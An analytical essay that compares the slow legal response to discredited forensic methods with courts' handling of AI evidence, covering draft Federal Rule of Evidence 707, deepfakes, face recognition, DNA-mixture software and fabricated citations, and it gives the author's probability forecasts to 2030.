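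The 24 delays contain far fewer than 24 independent events because the cases are connected. Hair and bite marks share a start date because one committee criticised both in the same report. The four finished delays in the relief column all end with the same Texas statute, a single legislative decision counted four times. DNA exonerations put pressure on several of the methods at once, and the Innocence Project worked on all of them.

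They are also a selected group. All five came to public attention because scientists discredited them, which leaves out methods that judges rejected at the start, like the blood-pressure lie test in *Frye*, and methods that nobody has properly tested. Leaving out the first group makes courts look slower than they are, and leaving out the second makes them look faster. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 reversals of established medical practice among 3,017 randomised trials, about 13%. Forensic scientists have run too few trials to produce a comparable figure.

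Nearly all the evidence is American, from a system with fifty sets of courts and thousands of police departments. England's experience with eyewitness evidence suggests that the delays would be shorter where one court or ministry can bind everyone, but one reform is not enough to estimate how much shorter.

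## How courts and police have responded to AI so far

Courts and police have been responding to some uses of AI for long enough that their delays can be measured in the same way as the forensic ones, from the first published criticism or failed test. Four uses have a useful record: AI output offered as evidence, face recognition, software that interprets mixed DNA, and legal research that produces nonexistent cases. Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images, have a shorter record.

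### A gap in the rule on experts

In 2017 Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that courts had many ways to test a human witness but few to test a machine that takes a witness's place. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish two problems. In the first, everyone knows that AI produced the evidence, and the dispute is about whether it is right. In the second, one side passes off AI output as a genuine recording or document.

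Judges have coped well with experts who openly acknowledge relying on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes two examples in the agenda book for its May meeting. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. He could not remember what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The court tried the same question more than once, got a different figure each time, and found his calculations untrustworthy. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert's patent valuation because he could not explain how one of his scoring tools worked.

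Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies. A technician who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program can report the result without knowing how the program works. A party can also file a certificate that a computer record is authentic, but this shows only where the output came from, not whether it is correct. The hearsay rule is little help because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

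### Rule 707, from proposal to symposium

The federal committee on evidence rules began studying AI in 2023. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that members did not want to reopen Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert and which they had just amended, so they drafted a new Rule 707. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's tests if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony.

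The committee approved the draft in May 2025, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). No comments had arrived by the committee's November meeting, held mostly by video during a government shutdown. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025) reports that attendees blamed the shutdown for some of the committee's slow progress. Five witnesses spoke at the first hearing, in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers were sceptical.

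The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline, and the total later passed 70. Of the 59, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes. Some feared that the rule would show lawyers how to get AI evidence admitted without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, praised the rule's aims but predicted that it would encourage unreliable evidence.

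Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three redrafts, which differed mainly on whether an expert was essential. Members preferred the middle version. It covers only "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, and it copies out Rule 702's tests instead of referring to them. To show that the output is reliable, a party "ordinarily" has to provide an expert who can explain how the system produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. The other side must have fair notice, and the rule exempts facts that judges accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

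The draft official note comes closer to what PCAST wanted for forensic methods than Rule 702 does. It advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them unless validation studies show that the system rarely makes mistakes.

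On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send this version of Rule 707 out for comment and unanimously agreed to discuss it in the autumn with technical experts and trial lawyers. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, included two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. The committee met in Boston on October 15, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. It had planned a symposium for that month on whether the AI rules were needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The overseeing committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

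### Should the committee wait?

Opponents of the proposed Rule 707 say it addresses a problem that has not yet arisen. One witness at the January hearings searched the case law and found no example of a party offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707, arguing that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how lawyers present evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A definition of AI could also soon go out of date, and federal rules take years to correct.

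The ACLU, the New York City Bar Association and federal public defenders are among those who want a rule now. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supports one. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho, told the committee that such evidence was already coming into cases, and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but police can also feed the data into an AI tool that infers who knows whom. Roth added that a judge could currently admit that inference through an ordinary witness with no reliability check.

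The search for cases is a weak guide to how common AI evidence is. It covered only generative AI, while the rule would also cover face recognition and pattern-finding software. A published ruling also usually exists only if a defence lawyer objected, a judge wrote an opinion and the defendant had not already pleaded guilty. The defenders gave the committee examples rather than a count, so their account does not settle the question either. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because the Justice Department offers much of this evidence and the defenders have to respond to it.

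The committee risks less by adopting a rule that courts seldom need than by waiting. Judges would seldom use such a rule, but if the committee waits and the evidence becomes common, trial judges will have admitted some of it in the meantime, and later judges can cite those rulings, as they did with bite marks. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a critic of the draft that speaks for corporate defendants, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The redraft only partly answers this question, because the expert who satisfies the judge before trial need not appear before the jury.

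### Deepfakes

Law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 that people could invent evidence with deepfakes and could also dismiss real recordings as fake. They called the second effect the "liar's dividend".

Rule 901's usual test of authenticity is easy to pass. A party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is usually sufficient. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard for suspected deepfakes. The party challenging the item would first have to offer evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely genuine than not. A judge who thought a video had a 40% chance of being genuine could let the jury see it today, but under the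 draft she would have to exclude it if the challenger had met the first requirement.

At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could take the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra agreed that this would be difficult but said there could be other clues, such as which device the file came from. Detection software is not dependable. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes tools that do well on clean test data but fail on real-world fakes. In October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes.

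The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed every federal trial judge. Of the 931 who replied (45%), only 15 (1.6%) had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The survey could count only the fakes that somebody challenged, so it gives little indication of how many went unnoticed. One judge described a defendant who had fabricated a recording that got another person indicted.

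In the best-known case, California judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed a lawsuit in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had submitted an AI-generated video of a witness. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* calls it one of the first documented cases of its kind. The video had obvious flaws, including a jarring cut after which the movements repeated. Courts have also faced the opposite problem, in which a party suggests that real evidence is fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, according to Thomson Reuters, a California court rejected a vague suggestion that a video might be a deepfake.

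Some lawyers think judges can manage with the rules they have. *Deepfakes in Court* argues that a judge can exclude a disputed item if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Mitchell notes that professional rules already forbid lawyers from making baseless claims, but thinks the problem will eventually need a systemic answer. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is genuine.

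The committee plans to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve in case deepfakes become common. But Furman told members that even if they published it in the summer of 2026, it could not take effect until December 1, 2028. They did not publish it, and each year they wait delays the earliest effective date by a year.

### Face recognition

Police use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's photograph with a database of faces and find the closest matches. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of whom worked for the FBI, tested six algorithms on police mug shots. All were less accurate on women, Black people and adults under 30. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms. Many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing two photographs, but some of the most accurate showed little difference in database searches.

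Even a small error rate matters in a large database. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, police who search 500,000 photographs can expect about five false matches, whether or not the culprit is in the database. Those five people will look a lot like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well pick that person.

In 2019 Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail after a false facial recognition match, though he had been 30 miles away at the time of the crime. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had linked his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera, and a security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a photo line-up. Police held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 Detroit police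 arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted eight such wrongful arrests. That is a minimum, because defendants often never learn that police used the software.

This secrecy helps explain why Daubert hearings have done little about face recognition. Police treat the match as a lead, and the jury hears from the witness who later picked out the suspect. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga details of the search that had led to him, including the software's error rates. Civil suits are another way to challenge police use of the technology. The rules committee's agenda book summarises one in which untrained officers matched a man against a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets. The court allowed his claim that the police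 department had failed to train them.

Cities and states moved earlier than the courts. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in May 2019, before anyone had publicised a wrongful arrest. Washington State passed a law on the technology in 2020, and Maine passed a stricter one in 2021. Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to serious crimes and forbids police from using a match as the only ground for an arrest. Some places later loosened their rules. Virginia largely prohibited local police from using face recognition in 2021 and relaxed the ban a year later. New Orleans adopted similar restrictions in 2020 and relaxed them in 2022.

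Detroit's rules on facial recognition are among the strictest, and they came from a lawsuit. When the city settled with Williams in June 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. It also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017, which few police forces have promised to do.

Police and courts depend on NIST for independent tests of these programs. Tech Policy Press' *October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reports that NIST suspended its biometric testing that month, while immigration officers were expanding their use of biometric tools.

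### Software for DNA mixtures

Swabs from a gun or a door handle often contain DNA from several people. Laboratory instruments show which genetic variants are present at about twenty places in the genome, but not which person each came from. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele estimate how well different combinations of people would explain the data. They report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if a stranger did.

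Suppose that at one place the program gives a weight of 0.7 to genetic type A, which the suspect has, and 0.3 to type B. If 5% of people have type A and 10% have type B, then:

LR = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.7 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 10.8

The program multiplies the ratios from all the places it tests. Twenty ratios of 10.8 would give more than 100 quintillion, so a juror may hear an enormous number that depends on modelling choices, such as how many people the analyst thinks contributed. In a 2016 New York murder case, STRmix linked a sample to the defendant, Oral Hillary, but TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted.

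Defendants have asked to read the programs' source code, because an error there can affect every case. In 2015 officials in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding fault in STRmix had affected results in about 60 cases. Companies reply that the code is a trade secret and that validation tests are a better check than reading it. Tests with known mixtures show how often a program goes wrong overall, but they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples.

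New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. In 2015 a Brooklyn judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded its results because scientists did not generally accept the program, though other judges kept admitting them. The next year a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to show the code to the defence in a gun case. The defence's expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. The city replaced the program with STRmix in January 2017. Caproni later sat on the committee that drafted Rule 707.

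Appeal courts have mostly accepted the commercial programs. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result, although the suspect had supplied only about 7% of the DNA, below the 20% at which PCAST considered the method proven. That year a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to let the defence examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order. But in 2022 New York's highest court upheld a conviction in which the defence never saw TrueAllele's code. The same court had ruled in 2020 that a judge should have held a Frye hearing on New York City's abandoned program, but found the error harmless.

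### Invented citations

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot could give plausible but wrong answers. Less than four months later, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Other judges began requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI or check its output. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion that lawyers must understand AI tools well enough to verify the output.

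Judges could act this fast without a new rule because courts already had the power to punish false filings, and a clerk can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. In June 2024 the federal appeals court covering Texas dropped a plan to make lawyers certify their use of AI, after many people objected that existing duties were enough.

The fines have not stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a public list of rulings on such material, had recorded more than 500 worldwide before the end of 2025. His list includes people without lawyers, and it covers only cases that judges noticed and wrote about.

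Some judges do not notice AI errors. In 2025 a Georgia appeal court threw out a divorce order that relied on cases that did not exist. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes the order as apparently the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who had used fake citations. At the time only two states had moved to require judges to learn enough about AI to spot such errors.

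### The delays so far

The table gives the earliest known American response of each kind, although the start date for DNA software comes from Australia. The numbers in brackets are years from the start date, and a plus sign marks a delay that has not ended.

| Use of AI | Start date | Official or professional standard | A court excludes or limits it | Review of old cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output as evidence | 2017, Roth's article | Federal rule proposed 2025, not adopted (9+) | 2024, *Weber* (7) | None known |
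| Deepfakes | 2018, Chesney and Citron | 2025, Louisiana law (7); no federal rule (8+) | 2025, Kolakowski's dismissal (7) | None known |
| Face recognition | 2012, Klare's test | 2019, San Francisco ban (7) | 2023, *Arteaga*, disclosure only (11) | 2024, Detroit agrees to an audit (12) |
| DNA-mixture software | 2015, Queensland fault | 2015, federal working group's validation guidelines (0) | 2015, Dwyer's ruling (0) | None known |
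| Invented citations | 2022, OpenAI's warning | 2024, Bar Association opinion (2) | 2023, Castel's fine (1) | None known |

Two of these start dates are debatable. Defence lawyers were challenging DNA software in court before 2015, so the zeros in that row mean only that the first published fault and the first responses came in the same year. For face recognition, counting from NIST's 2019 test instead of Klare's would shorten the delay before *Arteaga* from 11 years to 4 and put San Francisco's ban before the start date.

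## What the forensic record predicts for AI

Courts have already taken the quick steps on AI, such as fining lawyers for invented citations. But there is no federal rule on AI evidence yet, no known appellate ruling that excludes a face-recognition match, and no known review of old cases except the one Detroit agreed to. Such changes came slowly in forensic science. The probabilities below are original calculations from the forensic delays, not published forecasts, and each is based on a handful of events.

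### A federal rule by the end of 2030

One question to forecast is whether a federal evidence rule written for AI will be in force on December 31, 2030. The committee's draft Rule 707, on AI output offered without an expert, would count, and so would its draft Rule 901(c), on suspected deepfakes.

Federal rules go through at least seven stages of comment and review on a fixed calendar, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website. A draft published in August normally takes effect on December 1 two years later. Rule 707 was published in August 2025, and U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* listed it for December 1, 2027 before the committee held it back. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) put the rule "in any form" more than three years away. That fits the calendar, because a draft published in August 2027 would take effect on December 1, 2029. A draft published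 in August 2028 would take effect on December 1, 2030, and anything later would miss the deadline.

Let P1 be the chance that it publishes a draft in 2027, P2 the chance that it does so in 2028 if it did not in 2027, and S the chance that a published draft becomes a rule on schedule. Then:

chance = (P1 + (1 − P1) × P2) × S = (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15) × 0.50 = 0.16

The 20% and 15% are judgements. Members agreed in May 2026 to take both drafts to outside experts, which favours publication because it would let them publish the two together. Furman also reports that a narrow majority of the surveyed judges who had never faced a deepfake claim wanted the rules amended. But the Justice Department opposes any Rule 707, and Law360 has described officials as close to shelving the project.

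The 50% comes from four drafts that the committee has published in recent years. The 2023 change to Rule 702 succeeded. A change to Rule 801, on hearsay, cleared the Supreme Court and was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. Rule 707 went back for redrafting. The fourth draft, a change to Rule 609, would make it harder for prosecutors to use past convictions against defendants who testify. The committee approved it 7–2 in May 2026 with the Justice Department's support. Then the Judicial Conference's executive arm intervened and the department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*. Four drafts is a tiny sample, and it leaves out routine amendments that passed quietly, but an AI rule would start with the department already opposed.

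Readers who disagree with these inputs can substitute their own. The chance is 4% with inputs of 5%, 5% and 40%, and 41% with inputs of 40%, 30% and 70%.

The forensic delays give a similar answer. Counted from the first failed test, states created new routes to relief at a rate of 3.8% a year, which implies a 14% chance of action within four years (1 − exp(−0.038 × 4)). A single committee should be slower, because that rate measures how soon the first of fifty states acted, but this committee already has a draft, which could shorten the delay.

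The committee's own history gives a more hopeful estimate. Federal rulemakers took seven years after *Daubert* to amend Rule 702 and spent six on the 2023 amendment. They took up AI in 2023, so at the same pace they would finish in 2029 or 2030. But this estimate makes rulemaking look faster than it is, because it leaves out efforts that failed. Capra's separate rule for forensic methods and his ban on overstated conclusions never took effect.

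### The other uses of AI

Face recognition most resembles eyewitness identification. Thousands of police departments decide for themselves how to use it, states legislate one at a time, and the jury usually hears from a witness instead of about the software. Appeal courts acted against the forensic methods at a rate of 3.3% a year. At that rate, there is a 12% chance that an appeal court excludes a face-recognition match, or an identification that grew out of a match, by the end of 2030. The slower rate for methods that had already survived six years of criticism gives 6%, and the faster early rate gives 26%. At the forensic rate of 0.7% a year, the chance that police across the country stop using the software by then is about 3%.

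DNA-mixture software is closer to bullet-lead analysis, because a laboratory can drop a program on its own authority. Laboratories dropped the method in three of four past cases. The FBI ended both bullet-lead and gunshot-residue analysis, and New York City replaced its DNA program within about two years of the first ruling against it, but the FBI kept using microscopes to compare hairs. A common correction for so few cases adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%. So if someone finds a serious fault in a program that one laboratory controls, the laboratory will probably drop it within two years.

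A review of old cases is much less likely. Nearly ten years after New York City dropped its program, there is no known systematic review of the cases that used it. In the forensic record, reviews started at a rate of 2.8% a year, which implies an 11% chance that one starts by the end of 2030.

Invented citations are like the problem that England's Court of Appeal dealt with in *Turnbull*, since judges control their own courtrooms and could act at once. Training judges to spot AI errors is harder, because each state decides separately. In mid-2025 two states had moved to require it. Line-up reform spread at about one state a year between 2001 and 2009. At that pace, the five and a half years to the end of 2030 would bring 5.5 more states on average. The Poisson formula, which gives the chance of a particular number of independent events, can then estimate the chance of at least eight more,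 or ten in all:

1 − [sum for k = 0 to 7 of e^(−5.5) × 5.5^k ÷ k!] = 19%

At two states a year, it would be 86%. The faster pace is plausible because court systems can order training for their own judges without waiting for a legislature, so 50% seems a fair estimate. On November 24, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on AI whose tasks include recommending training.

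Deepfakes have no close forensic counterpart. Furman's minutes describe a New York appeal ruling that excluded a video as a suspected deepfake, and a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. Capra thought that draft Rule 901(c) would change both results. The committee was divided over whether the rule is needed yet. If the chance of any AI rule is 16%, and two-thirds of that chance includes Rule 901(c), then the chance of Rule 901(c) is 0.16 × 2/3, or about 11%.

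| Use of AI | Forensic route it most resembles | Next milestone | Likely wait from December 2026 | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output as evidence | Judges must exclude it | A federal rule on AI evidence in force | 7 to 32 years | 16% |
| Deepfakes | Judges must exclude them | Rule 901(c) in force | 10 to 50 years | 11% |
| Face recognition | Many police agencies, then judges | An appeal court excludes a match or what followed from it | 9 to 42 years | 12% |
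| DNA-mixture software | One laboratory can stop; old cases must be reopened | A systematic review of old cases begins | 10 to 50 years | 11% |
| Invented citations | A profession sets its own standard | Ten states require judges to learn about AI errors | 3 to 7 years | 50% |

The waits in the first four rows assume a constant yearly rate and span the middle half of outcomes, from 0.29 ÷ rate to 1.39 ÷ rate. The last row uses the two paces for state training rules. Few of these tools will last 40 years in their present form, so a change with a predicted wait that long may never come.

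### Why AI could take longer

AI systems can change before anyone finishes testing them. After the PCAST report, the number of well-designed studies of firearms comparison took about five years to grow from one to three. Guns and bullets hardly changed in that time, but AI companies often replace a model within a year. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department made a similar point in May 2026, when she urged the rules committee to wait because the contest between programs that make fakes and programs that detect them could look quite different in two years.

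Replacing a model can also destroy evidence, because the defence cannot rerun the model that produced a result if nobody kept a copy. A hair on a microscope slide, by contrast, can still yield DNA after thirty years, as Jesse Eldridge's case showed. In the draft note to Rule 707, the committee advises judges to ask what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. That would help only in cases that begin after the rule takes effect.

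Secrecy is a weaker reason to expect AI to differ from forensic science. New York's highest court upheld a conviction in which the defence never saw TrueAllele's code, but parts of forensic science were secret too. Ammunition makers treated their distribution data as trade secrets, and the FBI has not released the transcripts from its hair review. Researchers still discredited the bullet and hair comparisons, because they could test bullets and hairs without anyone's permission. A closed AI system is harder to study if its owner controls who may use it, which is why the draft note mentions research licences for independent evaluators.

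The most serious problem is probably that AI evidence has no equivalent of DNA testing. DNA exonerations forced the FBI to review its hair comparison cases, but no laboratory test will show that a jury believed a fabricated recording. Evidence law leaves authenticity to human judgement, which assumes that people can tell real recordings from synthetic ones or at least notice when they cannot. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, carries the abstract of an article that questions this assumption. IBTimes UK reports that Meta has joined OpenAI in warning about deepfakes in court.

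The problem is less severe for other uses. An alibi or a DNA test can still clear someone whom software wrongly picked from a database, and two DNA programs can contradict each other, as they did in Oral Hillary's case.

### Why AI could go faster

Researchers can measure error rates far more easily in software than in people. The bite-mark study needed dozens of dentists to volunteer, while a computer can run millions of comparisons, and neither fatigue nor awareness of being tested affects its results. But someone has to run the tests, and NIST suspended its biometric tests in October 2025. Error rates measured on clean photographs are also a poor guide to accuracy on blurry frames from a shop camera.

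Change came faster in fire investigation because companies can afford to litigate. Courts rejected AI-assisted calculations in *Weber* and *Nuvasive*, both civil disputes in which each side could challenge the other's expert. But the new fire guide did much less for defendants in arson trials. Corporate litigants also do not always want stricter rules. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) has asked the committee whether the AI rules are necessary and wants any rule to stay workable for companies.

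An agency can withdraw software at once, and one update can correct every copy, whereas no one could have retrained all the country's fire investigators overnight. But an agency can still be slow to act. New York City kept using its DNA program for more than a year after a judge had excluded the program's results.

A language model could also help check old cases by reading each trial transcript in minutes and flagging the three kinds of error that the FBI's hair reviewers looked for. But reading was only part of the delay. The Texas commission could assess testimony in only 58 of its 360 hair cases (16%), mostly because it could not get the transcripts, and a language model would need them too.

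Some other jurisdictions have already started to act on AI, which fits the pattern that a single body in control can act faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November. In Britain, a judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, as a Civil Justice Council report had recommended (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). However, an instruction from one judge is easy to issue, and neither step shows that courts will exclude any evidence.

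These arguments give reason to expect agencies to drop faulty AI tools faster than they dropped forensic methods, but not to review old cases faster. Lost records and the lack of a test like DNA make slow review a worse problem for AI.

### Is slow law a fault?

Legal scholars disagree about whether evidence law changes too slowly. Alexander Nunn argued in 2022 that the federal rules are lifeless and full of outdated provisions, and blamed a rulemaking process that takes years and involves many people. Capra and Liesa Richter replied in *Long Live the Federal Rules of Evidence!* Capra is the reporter and Richter the academic consultant for the committee Nunn criticised, so they know the process well and have a stake in its reputation.

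Capra and Richter (2019) wrote that constantly amending the evidence rules forces lawyers and judges to keep relearning them and risks unintended effects, but that refusing to amend them also endangers trials. In *Keeping Evidence Real*, Bernstein and Simon-Kerr (2026) blame the rulemaking process for the state of the rules and propose borrowing tools from federal administrative agencies to make it more accountable and effective.

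The best evidence for caution came from Thomas Allman, a lawyer who testified to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026. In the hearing transcript, he recalls years of work on Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic records in civil suits. "We jumped the gun in 2006", he said, and rulemakers had to redo the rule in 2015. North Carolina's 2007 law on sequential line-ups also supports caution. But the flawed rule lasted nine years, while bite-mark evidence has stayed in court for at least 27, and a committee can repeal a rule more easily than a prisoner can reopen a conviction.

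Allman and Capra also disagreed about how AI compares with forensic science. Allman thought that many forensic tests were reliable enough to need little more than an introductory expert, and that judges could come to accept AI tools in the same way. He said that anyone who offered AI output without an expert would be "a fool", because cross-examination would expose him. Capra answered that police officers who had only pressed the button were already introducing face-recognition results in criminal cases: "So maybe they're fools, but it seems to be working." The forensic record supports Capra, since courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence because of its long use, even after scientists had rejected it.

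Some committee members compare deepfakes to forgery rather than to discredited forensic science. Courts have dealt with forged signatures for centuries under ordinary rules, and offering a fake as evidence is a crime. If forgery is the right comparison, the forensic delays are irrelevant and no new rule is needed. Furman replied that deepfakes are very easy to make, very hard to detect, and unusually persuasive to a jury when they show a defendant doing something. That seems right for audio and video, but a fake letter written by a chatbot is probably not very different from one typed by hand.

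Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a change that would avoid the dispute over expertise. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he thinks existing rules handle most AI evidence but don't squarely stop a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the culprit. He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said, to statements by AI. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that hearsay law already has a developed framework for deciding which out-of-court statements to admit. His proposal would also have to go through federal rulemaking, so it would not avoid the delay.

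Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges instead of juries to decide whether recordings are authentic. She expected judges to wait at least three to five years for new tools, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that oversees federal rulemaking, defended the pace in May, telling members that deliberation is "a feature and not a bug".

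### Where the forensic record gives no guidance

The forensic cases concern examiners, police, prosecutors and judges who used a method. None of them involved making a manufacturer change its product, so they are not evidence of how fast governments will regulate AI developers. Licensing, safety testing before release, and liability for harm depend on legislatures and regulators with different powers and opponents. Drug or aviation regulation would be a better source for a base rate.

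The forensic record also does not cover tribunals outside the ordinary courts. All five forensic methods were used mainly in criminal cases, where the state usually offered the evidence. In claims for disability and veterans' benefits, the claimant offers evidence to the state, and some claims may rest on forged medical reports. Administrative law judges decide these claims, often from people without lawyers. The Justice Department has been preparing a survey of these judges, and in May 2026 it hoped to have the results by September.

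Past delays also cannot show what happens when a tool improves quickly. Bite-mark comparison was no better in 2009 than in 1975. An AI system that is unreliable today could be reliable in three years. A ruling against the old version could then keep out good evidence, in which case acting quickly would no longer be a success.

### Signs to watch

The first signs will come from rulemakers. If the federal committee publishes a draft AI rule in August 2027, the 16% estimate should rise to 50%, the chance that a published draft survives. If it does not, the estimate should fall to 0.15 × 0.50, or 7.5%. If there is still no draft after August 2028, a rule would have much chance only in an emergency, since the judiciary can speed up the process for urgent rules, according to U.S. Courts.

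States may act before then. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025) shows that its evidence committee took up the proposed Rule 707 in December 2025 and set its next meeting for December 4, 2026.

| By | The forecasts are too slow if | The forecasts are too fast if |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | The federal committee votes at its spring meeting to publish an AI rule | It takes AI off its agenda |
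| December 2027 | Ontario's rules are in force, or Colorado adopts a version of Rule 707 | Ontario's committee is still redrafting |
| December 2028 | An appeal court excludes a face-recognition match, or an identification that came from one | Appeal courts routinely uphold such matches, citing one another |
| December 2028 | A second survey finds that more than 10% of federal trial judges have faced a deepfake claim, up from 1.6%, and the committee responds with a draft | The share rises that far and the committee still waits |
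| December 2029 | New York or another jurisdiction begins reviewing old cases that used DNA-mixture software | Detroit's audit of face-recognition cases remains the only review of its kind |
| December 2030 | Ten or more states require judges to learn to spot AI errors | Fewer than five do |
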